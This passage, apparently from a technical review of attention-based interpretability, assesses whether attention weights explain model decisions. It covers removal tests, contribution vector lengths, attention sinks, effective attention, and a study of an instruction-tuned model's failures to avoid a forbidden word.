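Another weakness of Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace acknowledge, is that it counts every pair of tokens, including pairs that hardly matter. If two measures agreed perfectly on the ten most important tokens in a 179-token review but ranked the other 169 at random, τ would be only about 0.11. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. This is reasonable, but the noise could be worse for attention, which often gives many tokens tiny weights in no meaningful order. Jain and Wallace accept that the measures might agree well on the top few tokens.

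The correlations are good evidence against treating attention weights in a recurrent network as scores for the words in a heatmap, but they are not evidence that the weights inaccurately measure how the network mixed its hidden states.

### Tasks with a known answer

One way to get a ground truth is to build a task in which only one part of the input matters. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, gave a small network nine segments at a time. One segment came from one of three classes and determined the label, and the other eight were background. The network computed an attention weight for each segment, used the weights to average the segments, and classified the average.

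One trained network was 100% accurate but gave the most attention weight to the right segment only about 67% of the time. It had learned to favour segments from two of the classes over background, and background over segments from the third. For examples of the third class, the average was therefore mostly background, and the classifier had learned to label such averages correctly. A network could have attended to the right segment every time, but training did not produce one.

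This case clearly shows that a network can be accurate without its attention picking out the part of the input that determines the correct label. The weights still accurately recorded what this network averaged. The network recognised the third class by finding no sign of the other two, and a heatmap over the background is consistent with that. The planted answer is a ground truth about the task, but the network solved the task in another way.

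Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, instead measured how much information hidden states contain about the network's output, which avoids the problem of matching hidden states to words. In recurrent networks with the type of attention Jain and Wallace mainly used, hidden states with higher weights tended to contain more information. When the weights were nearly equal, their order was unreliable.

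To estimate the information, Wen and colleagues pooled the hidden states with the highest weight in each text, then those with the second highest, and so on. The result therefore applies to ranks across a whole dataset and does not show that the top token in a particular review was the most informative. The pattern also held when they trained networks to use attention weights different from the original ones. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that two quite different heatmaps for the same text can pass the test.

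### Removing the tokens with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention by setting a token's attention weight to zero, scaling up the other weights to sum to one, and checking whether the network's decision changed. Because they left the hidden states unchanged, a low score could not be due to the difference between a word and the hidden state at its position. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. Some attended to words, and others attended first to words and then to sentences.

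Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in the networks with two levels of attention, over 80% of the texts in every dataset kept the same label after either removal. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough for the decision. The invented scores for the film review show another possible reason. Removing "waste" moves all the attention to "time" and raises the average score from −4.6 to −3.0. The output rises from 0.01 to 0.047, which is still clearly negative.

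Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of the weight and its gradient.

The attention order often did better than the random order. But in every network whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order was faster than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it was slower. Ordering by the product of attention and gradient was often slightly better still. In networks without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

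The formula for the prediction helps explain these results. Each token contributes its weight times its score, α_t × s_t. Ranking by attention uses only α_t, ranking by gradient uses roughly s_t, and ranking by their product uses both. An attention weight also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a token supports the decision. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of −1, 4 and 2. The weighted average is 1.1, so the network predicts "positive". Removing the token with the largest weight raises the average to 3.2, making the prediction more positive.

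Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they defined importance strictly, in terms of the class the network chose. They conclude, with good support, that attention is not the best way to find what is responsible for a decision. This conclusion follows from what an attention weight leaves out, and it would hold even if only one set of attention weights were compatible with each output.

Many decisions also changed only after a large share of the tokens had been removed, especially when a recurrent layer had processed the whole text. They changed after fewer removals when the encoder mixed only close neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. This suggests that recurrent layers copy the relevant information to many positions, so no short list of hidden states is necessary for the decision.

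### Weight and contribution

In a transformer, each token contributes a whole vector instead of a single score. A head's output is

y = α_1 f(x_1) + α_2 f(x_2) + … + α_T f(x_T)

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring a token's contribution by the length of α_t f(x_t), not by α_t alone. Here α_t is the attention weight on token t, and f(x_t) is the vector the head computes from that token before applying the weight. An invented example shows the difference using two tokens, one of which is a separator, the marker that BERT's input format places after each passage.

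| Token | Weight | Vector f(x) | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| "waste" | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 |

The separator has nine times as much weight as "waste", but "waste" contributes more than four times as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia extracts. Separators had large weights but contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors, but its attention weights hardly depended on word frequency.

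The length of a contribution vector is a better guide than its attention weight, but it does not measure the effect on the prediction either. The contributions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each have length 1, but they cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later layer uses.

A large weight on a short vector still matters because the weights sum to one, so less weight is left for the other vectors. In the example, the head's output is (0.09, 0.4). If the separator had no weight, "waste" would get all the weight, and the output would be (0, 4). The separator's vector adds almost nothing to the output, but its weight reduces the contribution of "waste" to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A test that changes the separator's weight while holding the other weights fixed would miss this effect.

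### Attention sinks

In large language models, many heads similarly put most of their attention on the first token, regardless of the token's meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant, so training leads the head to put the surplus weight where it does little harm.

If the sink's vector is zero, the head's output is

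y = (1 − α_sink) × (weighted average of the other tokens' vectors)

The weights in this average are the other tokens' attention weights, scaled up to sum to one. The factor 1 − α_sink therefore scales the head's output. When the sink's weight is 0.99, the head outputs almost nothing, and when it is 0.2, the output is at 80% of full strength. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the weight on the sink as an implicit gate. It corresponds to the explicit gate in newer designs such as Qwen3-Next, where a separate number scales the head's output.

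Whether a sink is idle therefore depends on whether we mean the token or the weight on it. The token may contribute nothing while its weight determines how much the head contributes. A heatmap that highlights the first token may correctly indicate that the head was nearly switched off, but it is misleading if we read it as showing that the model relied on that token.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the question of whether heads that attend mostly to a sink can be removed. It cites evidence that sinks are concentrated in specialised heads in highly redundant parts of the network. It also cites 2025 work by Barbero and colleagues, who found that removing the first token can seriously damage a model that learned to rely on it. These findings are compatible, because the model may need somewhere to put surplus attention even if it could do without some of the heads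 that use it.

However, a high average weight on the sink does not show that a head is dispensable. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in multimodal models, removing heads with similar sink scores could either improve or reduce performance. The paper suggests that the sink's own vectors contain useful information. If so, the formula above is incomplete.

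An average can also hide a head that is rarely active. Suppose one head always puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink. Another puts all its attention there in 19 texts out of 20, and in the last text attends only to other tokens. Both average 0.95, but the second head may be essential in that last text.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims that transformers with softmax need sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger. This result would apply only to that kind of network and task. Other designs can avoid the need for sinks, for example by adding an explicit gate or by changing softmax so that a head's weights can all approach zero. A model trained with ordinary softmax may still rely on its sink, just as a news classifier may rely on attention that its task does not require.

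### The part of the pattern that cannot affect the output

As Brunner and colleagues showed, some changes to a head's attention weights have no effect on its output when the text is long. If v_t is the value vector of token t and we change the token's weight by δ_t, the output stays the same exactly when

δ_1 v_1 + δ_2 v_2 + … + δ_T v_T = 0

With 512 tokens and vectors of 64 entries, there are 64 equations in 512 unknowns, so at least 448 independent directions are free, or 447 when the weights must also sum to one.

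If two sets of weights produce the same output, their difference satisfies these equations. Conversely, adding any solution of the equations to a set of weights leaves the output unchanged, provided no weight becomes negative. The free directions are therefore the only reason the head's output does not determine its attention pattern.

The figure of 448 counts the directions in which the weights could change. It does not measure how much of the actual pattern lies in those directions, so it does not mean that seven eighths of the attention is wasted. Nor does it mean that particular tokens are unused. In the earlier example with token scores of 3, 1 and −1, the free direction is (1, −2, 1), which involves all three tokens.

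Effective attention, the weights minus the part that has no effect, is easy to calculate when each token has a single score. The weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) give an average of 1.5, and the effective weights are

(1.5 / (3² + 1² + (−1)²)) × (3, 1, −1) ≈ (0.41, 0.14, −0.14)

These also give 1.5, but one is negative and they sum to 0.41. The calculation uses only the output and the scores, so the weights (0.25, 0.75, 0) lead to the same result. Effective attention is unique because it discards the differences between attention patterns that give the same output. It can therefore show how the output relates to the tokens' vectors, but not how the head distributed its attention.

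Effective attention can correct a misleading heatmap. BERT's ordinary attention weights peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, but Brunner and colleagues found that this peak disappears in effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found that effective attention is less tied to separators. They think it has more potential than the ordinary weights to show which linguistic features BERT uses for a task, and they recommend it for studying transformers.

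The peak can disappear because the formula always gives a token whose vector is zero an effective weight of zero. But this correction is less dependable than multiplying the weight by the vector's length, because in a short text effective attention can be identical to ordinary attention. A separator with a very short vector could then keep a weight of 0.9 even though it adds almost nothing.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective weights are not a probability distribution, and proposes a unique version whose weights are. Brunner and colleagues had considered requiring the weights to be positive and sum to one, but found it unclear how to interpret the result, because it no longer separates the part that affects the output from the part that does not. Effective weights and the 2024 version each give one answer per output, so we cannot choose between them on uniqueness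 alone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that a head may be unable to produce the alternative attention weights, and a count makes this objection more precise. A query vector in BERT has 64 entries, so if the keys stay fixed, the head can change a pattern of 512 weights in at most 64 independent ways. Keeping the output the same imposes 64 equations. By this count, there may be no free directions left, though isolated alternatives could still exist.

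Their own argument concerns the table of weights for all tokens. Before softmax, every row of this table is a combination of at most 64 rows. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, constructed 1,000 random alternative tables for each, and found that every alternative needed more independent rows than the head could produce. This is good evidence that the head cannot produce most of the alternatives the algebra allows. But a random table nearly always has as many independent rows as possible, so the test does not rule out that the head could produce specially chosen alternatives.

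Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using shorter keys to reduce the number of patterns a head can produce. In their small classifier, accuracy on IMDb was 88.4% with one-entry keys and 80.3% with 64-entry keys. They warn that harder tasks may need longer keys.

### When attention separates outcomes in language models

Some attention heads have patterns that are easy to interpret. Bibal and colleagues describe studies of BERT and GPT-2 that found heads that attend to particular parts of speech or link grammatically related words, such as verbs and their direct objects. These patterns describe what a head generally does. To explain why a model gave one answer and not another, we also need to know whether the pattern differs between the two cases.

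Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, tested whether the information that attention collects helps the prediction. They added a gate that can weaken each token's or passage's contribution after the attention weights have been applied. In one task, a model related to BERT had to find the passages that support the answer to a question. On average, the trained gates let through 89% of the contribution from supporting passages and about half of that from irrelevant ones. Attention had therefore collected material that the gates learned to suppress.

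Training the gates raised the ranking score only slightly, from 0.911 with the gates fixed open to 0.914. Training adjusts the gates to reduce the loss, so they show what is useful for the task. But an irrelevant passage that gets through a half-open gate can still influence the answer, and an explanation of a mistake might have to mention that passage.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared a model's attention when it obeyed an instruction to avoid a word with its attention when it failed to. Rana gave 2,500 prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France and tell the model not to use the word "Paris". The model often used the forbidden word anyway. A natural explanation is that naming the word draws attention to it and away from "Do not".

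The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. This pattern alone therefore doesn't explain why the model failed, though it would have seemed convincing to someone who looked only at the failures.

The last layers separated failures from successes much better. Rana looked at prompts where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction. With the instruction, its average probability at the final layer was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, which is that the model chose the word. Patching provides better evidence. When Rana replaced late-layer activations with those from a run without the instruction, the forbidden word's probability rose by up to 0.38 in successes. The same replacement in early layers had no effect.

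On these prompts, the MLP block in the last layer raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. The attention heads in that layer lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes, so their contributions differed somewhat even though the attention weights looked almost the same. The heads may have mixed different vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis would suggest.

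The study has one author and covers one fairly old model. Its attention figures are averages over all the heads in a layer, so a few heads might attend differently in failed runs without visibly changing the average, especially if others shift in the opposite direction. Patching the attention weights of individual heads from successful runs into failed ones would test this.
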